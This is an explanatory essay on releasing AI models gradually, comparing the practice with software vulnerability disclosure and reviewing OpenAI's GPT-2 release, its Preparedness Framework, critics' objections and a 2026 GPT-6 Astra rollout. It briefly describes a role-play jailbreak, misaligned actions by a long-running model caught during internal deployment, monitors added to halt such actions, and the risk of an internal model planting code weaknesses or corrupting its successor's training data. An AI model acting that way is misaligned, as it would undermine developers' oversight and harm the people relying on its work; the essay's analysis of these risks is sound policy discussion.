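# Releasing AI gradually as a safety strategy, and what the internet's security history says about it

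## What gradual release is, and how a security flaw gets repaired

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using lessons from real use to improve safeguards and the next system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and several other developers argue that this makes AI safer because real use exposes failures that tests miss and society gets time to adjust. Some critics reply that companies would release early anyway because they have a product to sell. Others think the makers of a dangerous technology should show it is safe before anyone uses it. Both supporters and critics cite the history of the internet, whose engineers built much of its security by repairing what attackers had broken.

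### Models, weights and access

The systems discussed here are general-purpose AI, software that can hold a conversation, write computer code, make images or carry out tasks on a computer, instead of doing one specific job. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers feed enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of connected nodes. A training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Nobody writes out the rules it follows. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

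The public usually uses a model as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful content. A company can often make repairs by changing other parts of the system, without changing the model's weights.

A company can give users access to a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model), or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws finer distinctions, with six levels of access from fully closed to fully open.

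The most important step for safety is the move from hosting a model to making it downloadable. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, such as training, monitoring, filters or restricted access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen a safeguard for all users at once. Once the weights are public, users can remove many safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

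### From training to general release

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model acquires its broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this work with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Tests of a model's abilities and behaviour before anyone puts it to use are called pre-deployment evaluation. Their results do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, a known weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

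After testing a model, a developer often has its own staff use it for real work before any public release. This is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed this way first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models later go on sale while others are only ever used inside the company. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their public release.

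*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure among the internal uses of models. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the data that will train its successor. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice asks them to describe how they use a model. But according to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information about internal deployment a company must disclose. A company can therefore start using a model, with these risks, well before the public has heard of it.

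External deployment means making a model available to people and organisations outside the developer, either all at once or gradually. In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first, then extends access to the same system as evidence comes in. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a few selected customers use a hosted copy before access widens. The developer can easily update or withdraw that copy if something goes wrong. A developer that plans to publish the weights can also offer hosted access for a while before letting anyone download them. After general release, the developer monitors and updates the model for as long as it stays in service.

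Staged release applies to a single system, while iterative deployment applies to a series of them. A company could release each new model to everyone on its first day and still practise iterative deployment, as long as it learned from each one.

### Two claims in one phrase

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, iterative deployment is meant to improve the company's understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The benefits may be a good reason to release a model, but they don't show that it is safe. The first two purposes do involve claims about safety, and those claims need different evidence.

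One claim is that the developer learns from gradual release. It might learn about two kinds of failure. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, such as by having it write messages for a fraud. Misalignment is a model acting against what its developer or user intends. The claim holds only if the failure appears in use, somebody notices it and tells the developer, and the developer can act on it before the damage grows too large. One can check each condition against the record of actual releases.

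The other claim is that society adapts. The people who must learn are mostly outside the company, such as teachers, bank staff, hospital managers, legislators and water system operators. To build defences, they need an adaptation buffer, which is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. For biological risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can spot a dangerous sequence before they make it. The report finds little concrete evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI risks.

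One of the two claims can be true without the other. A developer may learn a great deal from a quiet trial with fifty customers while the rest of society hasn't adapted at all. Or the public may get used to a tool whose maker has ignored every complaint. The two goals can also conflict, since a small trial limits the harm from an undiscovered failure but does little to prepare people who never hear of it. And a buffer depends on the pace of the whole industry. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model next month, one company's patience gives society very little extra time.

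### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break security. US law defines the term broadly, to include any attribute of hardware, software or procedures that could help defeat a security control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reproduces this definition in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, and a patch is the change that removes it. A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years before anyone writes an exploit.

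Someone who finds a security flaw and says nothing leaves users exposed to the next person who finds it, but a public warning without a patch may help attackers more than users. The customary solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately so that a patch exists before the flaw becomes public.

The early internet had few such customs. It linked universities, laboratories and government offices, and its designers could assume that users broadly trusted one another. Its basic protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data, therefore lacked many security checks. A mail server, for example, had no built-in way to check that a message came from the sender it named. Engineers added much of the missing protection later, often after an attack had shown the need for it. The *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure), published by Carnegie Mellon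 University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), dates the centre's work on coordinating disclosure to its founding in 1988, the year a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network. Learning from exploitation means improving security by repairing what attackers have broken and changing practice so that it does not happen again.

### One software flaw, from discovery to patch

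Suppose a researcher discovers that an oddly formed request to a file-sharing program lets a stranger read other people's files. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes what should happen next. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the program, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach. An analyst at the vendor checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is. Programmers then write and test a patch, and the vendor and researcher publish a description of the flaw along with the patch. Finally, the organisations that run the program install the patch.

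Much of the etiquette for each step is now written down. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), co-written with four American, Japanese, Dutch and British partner agencies, suggests answering the researcher within two or three business days. It advises vendors to let the researcher check the patch and to search the product for other flaws of the same class. During this period everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, but not for too long, because an attacker may find it independently and a secret is more likely to leak when many people share it. The public notice should include a CVE identifier, a standard reference number that lets people everywhere refer to the same flaw.

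If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Without such a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

The last step, installing the patch, may be the slowest. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and owners have to learn of it, test it and find a convenient time to apply it. This is one reason CISA discourages the "silent fix", in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw. Once an owner installs a sound patch, however, the result is clear-cut, and the odd request that used to open a stranger's files now gets an error message.

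### One model failure, from report to changed model

Suppose a user finds that an AI assistant will give dangerous instructions it normally refuses if the request is written as a scene from a play. Researchers call such a trick a jailbreak. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would class it as a flaw, defined as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability has nearly the same wording but mentions only security. The broader definition brings in many more disputable cases, because reasonable people disagree about what an assistant should refuse to write, whereas few would defend a program that shows private files to strangers. *FLARE-AI* uses the term "incident" when somebody has already been harmed.

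People in both fields want outsiders' reports because a maker's own tests will not find everything, but the channels for reporting AI flaws are much less settled. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed, and people post many jailbreaks on social media instead. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user came through the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms have a specific field only for the model's name.

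The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Software has coordinators for flaws that affect several companies, and some of them now accept AI reports, but Longpre and colleagues found that the recipients of AI reports do not pass them on by default. The user has to know to write to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form through which a user can send one report to several developers and registries.

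When the report arrives, the developer tries to reproduce the failure, as a software vendor would. But the model may refuse the request on one attempt and comply on the next, a problem software vendors mostly don't have, so staff have to find out how often the model fails and with what wording.

The two processes differ most clearly in the repair itself. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, because nobody wrote the behaviour in. The developer can train the model further on examples of the right response, which changes the weights, or leave the weights as they are and add a filter or a monitor to the system around the model. It can also restrict access while it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such repair. During limited internal deployment of a model that could work unattended for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour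 that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. Before restoring limited access, it replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place.

In that replay, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions but not all, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is the company's own account, and it gives no rates. Even if it is accurate, the success differs from that of the file-sharing patch, because the failure has become rarer and easier to stop but the developer still has to watch for it.

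Distributing a fix, by contrast, can be far easier than with ordinary software. When a company hosts the model, it updates the copy on its servers and every user has the new version, without thousands of administrators having to install it. This advantage disappears when the weights are downloadable. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and people who liked the old behaviour have good reason to keep the old copy.

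### The question in dispute

In both stories, the repair started only after the product was in use and someone had encountered the flaw. Most people accept that risk for a file-sharing program. The approach becomes harder to accept as the possible harm grows, and it doesn't work for an irreversible failure, because nobody can correct the failure or use what they learned from it. The main alternative comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a developer may have to present a safety case before a system is put to a given use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

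OpenAI accepts that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and that it might then limit them to controlled settings or trusted users. Anyone who demands proof of safety before any use would have to deal with the evaluation gap, since the tests behind that proof may miss what matters. So the disagreement is about which failures a developer may leave for real use to reveal, in which systems, and at which stage of release.

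## The case for releasing early and in steps

OpenAI arrived at its theory of gradual release through a single model that it was nervous about publishing. People outside the company now hold versions of the theory, and a political scientist had worked out much of its logic in the 1980s.

### GPT-2, published in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for several plausible paragraphs, though a good result took a few tries and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others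 or automate spam. It instead published a version less than a tenth the size.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

OpenAI then released larger versions to the public, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, including the weights, on 5 November, as Synced reported that day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI called this a staged release, although most people got a series of larger models rather than wider access to a single one. Only its research partners got the largest versions early.

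In those nine months, OpenAI learned more about how GPT-2 could be misused. Its six-month follow-up in August reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Researchers at Cornell University ran that study, and a person chose some of the samples to imitate a disinformation team. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it added that the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working detector would need to recognise 99.9% or more. The Cornell group also scored credibility out of ten, and the full model got 6.91 against 6.72 for the version half its size. This small gain made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI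 had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

Of these findings, only the absence of misuse came from watching what the public did. The rest came from surveys and experiments by OpenAI and its partners, who had access to the unreleased model anyway. So GPT-2 is better evidence for letting outside researchers study a model early than for showing that public use exposes failures. It is also impossible to tell how much the delay achieved, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models.

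OpenAI went ahead with the remaining stages partly to give the field an example to learn from. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating its own. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had copied the staged approach for a model called Grover, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

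### From a precaution to a principle

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2024) explained why in a comment to the NTIA, a US agency that was collecting views on downloadable models. Sales would help pay for research, and the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access. The comment also describes how OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the weights had been public.

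ChatGPT followed in November 2022, built on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had already finished training the stronger GPT-4 by then, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The company launched GPT-4 in March 2023, after a delay of about six months. Brockman says that OpenAI released the weaker model first for a practical reason, to test its servers under real use before GPT-4 arrived, and that he did not expect it to take off.

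A few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI made a general case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," it wrote, using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted people and institutions to experience the benefits and drawbacks of weaker systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". It also wanted to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right.

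*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) set out the premise behind gradual release. OpenAI explained that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. In that case, developers could do little but rehearse for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they deserved. The company now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It concluded that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

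OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, over-cautious thinking. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the GPT-2 release had already been iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since given an account closer to Brundage's. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said it had led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also asked society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and work out how to integrate it, Euronews (2026) reported.

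### The argument and what it rests on

The argument for gradual release assumes that progress is continuous. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, today's model is a good guide to the next one, and the fixes and habits developed now will still be useful next year. Researchers can check whether past progress was smooth, but the argument also needs future progress to be smooth, which past evidence can't settle. OpenAI itself warned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 it also expected the transition to powerful AI to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it began slowly. Progress could be continuous and still too fast for anyone to learn from one system before the next arrives.

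Steady progress in a model's skill can also produce sudden changes in its effects. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes twenty steps, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack about once in 87 attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 95%, it completes the attack more than once in three attempts. The people defending the network would see successful attacks go from rare to common, even though tests of single steps showed only steady improvement.

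The next claim is that no set of tests can reveal everything a model will do or everything people will do with it. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The evidence for this is good, and includes the unexpected behaviour of the long-running model described earlier. The claim holds whether or not progress is continuous, and a sudden jump would, if anything, make old tests less useful. But the argument for the benefits of release also assumes that what users discover about this model will apply to its successor, which depends on progress being continuous.

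Another argument for gradual release is that legislators, employers and the public mostly respond to what they have experienced, and easily put off warnings about a system that doesn't exist yet. This is plausible, and historians could in principle test it against other technologies, but OpenAI's statements assert it without much evidence. The argument also doesn't depend on continuity. But experience can mislead people, since someone who has watched a chatbot make silly mistakes for two years may be less inclined to prepare for one that doesn't.

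Supporters of this view also think that several small shocks do less harm than one large one. A bank that loses a little money to AI-written fraud can change its procedures before better fraud arrives. This argument depends on AI capabilities improving continuously. If a developer has already made a large leap in capability, staged release can slow the effects but can't turn the leap into several small ones. People also need time to recover between shocks, and none of the shocks can be an irreversible failure.

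The last step in the argument is that developing AI in secret would be worse. A company that stops releasing models may keep building them. Its staff may use ever stronger models while outsiders learn nothing, so the world would have no practice when a powerful system finally arrived. Whether companies would do this is an empirical question about their incentives. The bigger weakness is that the argument compares release only with building the same systems at the same speed in secret. Release compares well with that, but it may not be better than building them more slowly. OpenAI thinks stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable, but in 2023 it also wrote that a slower arrival of powerful AI would be "easier to make safe".

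### Sutskever moves towards gradual release

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, without selling weaker products first. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance."

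His reason was that people cannot imagine powerful AI. They may find an essay about what it will do interesting, but seeing a machine do those things affects them more than any essay can. He thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. He predicted that once AI was visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety. He suggested that AI's mistakes are why it does not yet feel powerful. All of this supports the claim that society adapts through exposure, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the developer finds and repairs faults.

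Patel could not think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the final product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, he said, and bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, are harder to find. He thought this was mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. Newcomers often find this comparison the most persuasive part of the case, but it depends on how much of the improvement came from use. Aircraft makers also test a design, and regulators examine it, before it carries passengers. And after a crash, investigators can study the wreckage and help improve the rest of the fleet, which might not be possible after a severe enough AI failure.

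Sutskever answered that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the open question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". But if the first release is already a superintelligence, nobody will have had a weaker system to practise on, however slowly the company then widens access.

Sutskever had not abandoned SSI's original plan. Asked whether the company still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe", and he still saw an advantage in staying out of a market that forces every company in it to make difficult trade-offs. He said only that his change of mind might affect the company's plans. He also expects a future system to arrive more like a bright trainee than a finished expert, and to learn each job after deployment. That would make gradual introduction almost unavoidable, but it would complicate the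 case for learning from release, because after six months of use the system would differ somewhat from the one its maker had tested.

### Trial and error as a theory of safety

The general theory is older than any of these companies. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, set it out in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies deal with risky technology. He contrasted anticipation, which means trying to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, which means building the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear, and to recover and learn from them. He thought that governments of his day relied too heavily on anticipation, and he criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm.

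Wildavsky argued in part that the same thing often creates some dangers and protects against others. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week, so forbidding the run also takes away the protection. In the same way, he thought, a society that blocks a new technology because of its possible harms loses its protection against other harms. That loss is harder to see because nobody can point to the people the technology would have saved. Most of the dangers people imagine also never arrive, and the money and attention devoted to them are not available for the one that nobody imagined.

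Wildavsky preferred anticipation to trial and error where people can reliably predict a danger and know what to do about it. He favored resilience where they can't predict what will go wrong or don't know which remedy would work. He also wanted many small trials by independent people, so that everyone could learn from an error without the whole system failing.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Developers are poor at predicting how people will use a general-purpose model, which favours resilience. But some dangers are easy to name in advance, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, and by Wildavsky's test a society should prevent those if it knows how. The requirement for small, independent trials is harder to meet. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users, and a company that changes the model behind a service of that size is running a single,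 very large trial.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, apply the idea of resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Laboratories may produce a new method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before it has much effect. On this view, the world has time to adapt mainly because hospitals, courts and offices change slowly, and only secondarily because of any developer's release schedule. This kind of continuity differs from OpenAI's and is sturdier in some respects, because it could survive a sudden jump in what models can do.

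Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm from any source, with measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for critical infrastructure. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, a policy they call nonproliferation. They doubt that anyone could enforce it for long, and think it would concentrate power and create single points of failure, where one breach or bad decision would affect everybody.

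Narayanan and Kapoor's account is more comforting about jobs than about attacks, because a hospital may need ten years to reorganise itself around a new tool, while a criminal can start using it the day it appears. They reply that defenders can use AI too, and that many of the best defences are outside the model. For example, an email service can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. That works where a defence already exists or someone can build one in time. They accept that their recommendations follow from their view of AI's future, and that people who expect superintelligence soon will want other policies.

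### When OpenAI says it would hold back

OpenAI has never said that it would release everything. In 2023 it named three harms that could outweigh the benefits of deployment: help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. It said that if they did, it would "significantly change" its plans.

By 2024 OpenAI had a more definite rule. Its Preparedness Framework for judging catastrophic risks graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI told the NTIA that it would not deploy a High or Critical model unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. It considered Critical models dangerous enough to apply the rule to training them too.

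The same comment suggested a middle course for a model that poses severe risks. The developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure, or limit access for a while, to give them time to prepare before wide release. OpenAI compared this with coordinated disclosure, in which everyone is waiting for a patch. But a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities threatens thousands of programs at once, so no single patch would make it safe to release.

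In 2025 OpenAI added that it might withhold a dangerous system and publish only the tools or technologies the system had developed. Altman's principles of April 2026 also allow for a change of course. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI may one day have to weigh giving people more power through AI against making society more resilient.

OpenAI soon had to apply its rules to a model at the top of its scale. *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority,"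 Brockman said on a call reported in RTHK's *OpenAI takes it slow and safely in GPT-6 rollout* (2026).

Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. The Critical rating led OpenAI to restrict access to some of the model's abilities rather than prevent its wide release. General users would get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with monitors that OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A small group of testers would get the model's advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

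OpenAI also described the condition for release differently than in 2024, when it promised to bring the risk down to Medium. For Astra, it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The newer wording gives outsiders less to check, and the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement. In 2023, OpenAI had called for independent audits before release and for public standards on when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw it from use.

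## The charge that safety is a justification for shipping

Some critics think OpenAI's theory of gradual release describes what a company in a race would do anyway, which is to sell a product as soon as it works, see what customers do with it, fix the worst problems and start on the next version. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's 2025 statement of the theory "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world".

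Gradual release could be safe even if the critics are right about the motive, because a policy can be both profitable and sound. But if they are right, OpenAI's confidence in the policy is poor evidence that it is safe, and the company would probably drop the cautious parts once they became expensive. The critics make several charges, some with much better evidence than others.

### Who has to prove what

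Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed OpenAI's new account of it. He denied that the release's caution rested on any belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, but he was more concerned about the purpose of the account. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his worry that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

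The burden of proof matters because the evidence before a release is usually limited. If tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on whether the company releases or waits by default. According to the theory of gradual release, the best evidence comes from real use, so anyone urging caution who must prove danger before release has to do so without that evidence.

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the original worry looks foolish only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do in public, and releasing it in steps let OpenAI find out while it could still stop the release. The precaution may have been reasonable even though the harm never happened.

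OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a month after Brundage's criticism, partly addresses it. Once a test shows that a model has reached the High level of capability, the framework requires safeguards before release, even if nobody has yet suffered any harm. OpenAI accepts in a footnote that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

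But these rules cover only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The same revision removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for their power to manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of use and on monitoring for violations afterwards (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). One outside safety researcher found this reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test in a laboratory. The change is also a clear example of the default Brundage described, because OpenAI releases the model first and any evidence of harm comes later.

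### ChatGPT, Claude and the race

ChatGPT's launch may have shortened the time the world has to prepare for powerful AI. Mowshowitz calls the launch a "starting gun" and says it led to a huge increase in spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared ChatGPT's launch with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, Claude. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until other companies had similar products on the market, launching it in March 2023. The report was about costly signals, which are promises or actions that others have reason to believe because faking them would require a sacrifice.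 It treated Anthropic's delay as one because the company gave up the chance to be first. OpenAI had also sent a signal by publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought ChatGPT had overshadowed it by pushing competitors to hurry.

Brockman's account of the launch as a test of the servers gives OpenAI a partial defence, since it suggests that the company did not set out to start a race. If so, however, the release that did most to introduce the public to modern AI was also not a planned step in society's adaptation. Anthropic's restraint may have achieved little. It delayed one chatbot by some months, but another company released one anyway, and the public learned nothing from Anthropic's unreleased version.

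Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and both left in May 2024. Leike criticized the company's priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI dissolved the team. According to Nolan, half a dozen people familiar with its work said OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of computing power the company had promised for safety.

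Leike's statement carries weight because he had seen the company's decisions from the inside, but it is one man's account of a long disagreement. In the same week, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike did not say that releasing models gradually was wrong, but his charge weakens the case for it indirectly, because a company can only learn from its releases if it pays enough people to study what went wrong.

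That question came up again in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Days instead of months

A race can also shorten testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the company released its revised risk framework shortly after these reports.

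OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, largely by automating tests. In the framework, it similarly argues that new training methods let it improve its models more often, so it wants automated tests that can keep up, with slower investigations by experts to check that those tests measure the right things.

Automation can explain much of the change without any loss of safety, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. It helps much less with failures that nobody has thought of, because someone has to imagine a failure before writing a test for it. If the GPT-4 tester was right, the extra weeks mattered because people kept finding problems they had not been looking for. A company that cuts those weeks leaves more problems for its customers to find. It can describe this as learning from real use, but it could have learned some of the same lessons before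 release.

### If a rival releases first

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

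Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Marcus said the clause showed that none of OpenAI's promises on safety were "carved in stone".

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI may protect very few people by refusing to offer a better-guarded one. OpenAI also published the clause in advance, although it could have kept quiet and lowered its standards later.

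But every company can reason this way. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second can then justify releasing its own with slightly better safeguards, because the added risk is small compared with the existing risk. A third can do the same, and the least careful company ends up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the company applies it strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

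Competitors' behaviour can also affect the decision without the clause. The framework lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's conduct changed the result. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch thought the new version clearer than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

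The clause may not last. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

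### The public as test subjects

If real use exposes failures that tests miss, some users will run into those failures. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made the same charge at more length in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagined a drug company announcing that it would deal with a medicine's known safety problems by selling it gradually. He wrote that nobody would accept this, because drug companies must first test a medicine on volunteers who know they are taking part in a trial.

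Drug trials are a kind of staged release, with more patients at each phase and further study after the drug goes on sale, so Mizrahi's comparison doesn't count against releasing AI in steps. But the AI version lacks the volunteers' informed consent and the outside body that decides whether the next phase may begin. OpenAI can answer that its users choose to use ChatGPT and accept its terms, but that consent is weak when the company itself does not know what will go wrong, and it doesn't cover people who never signed up.

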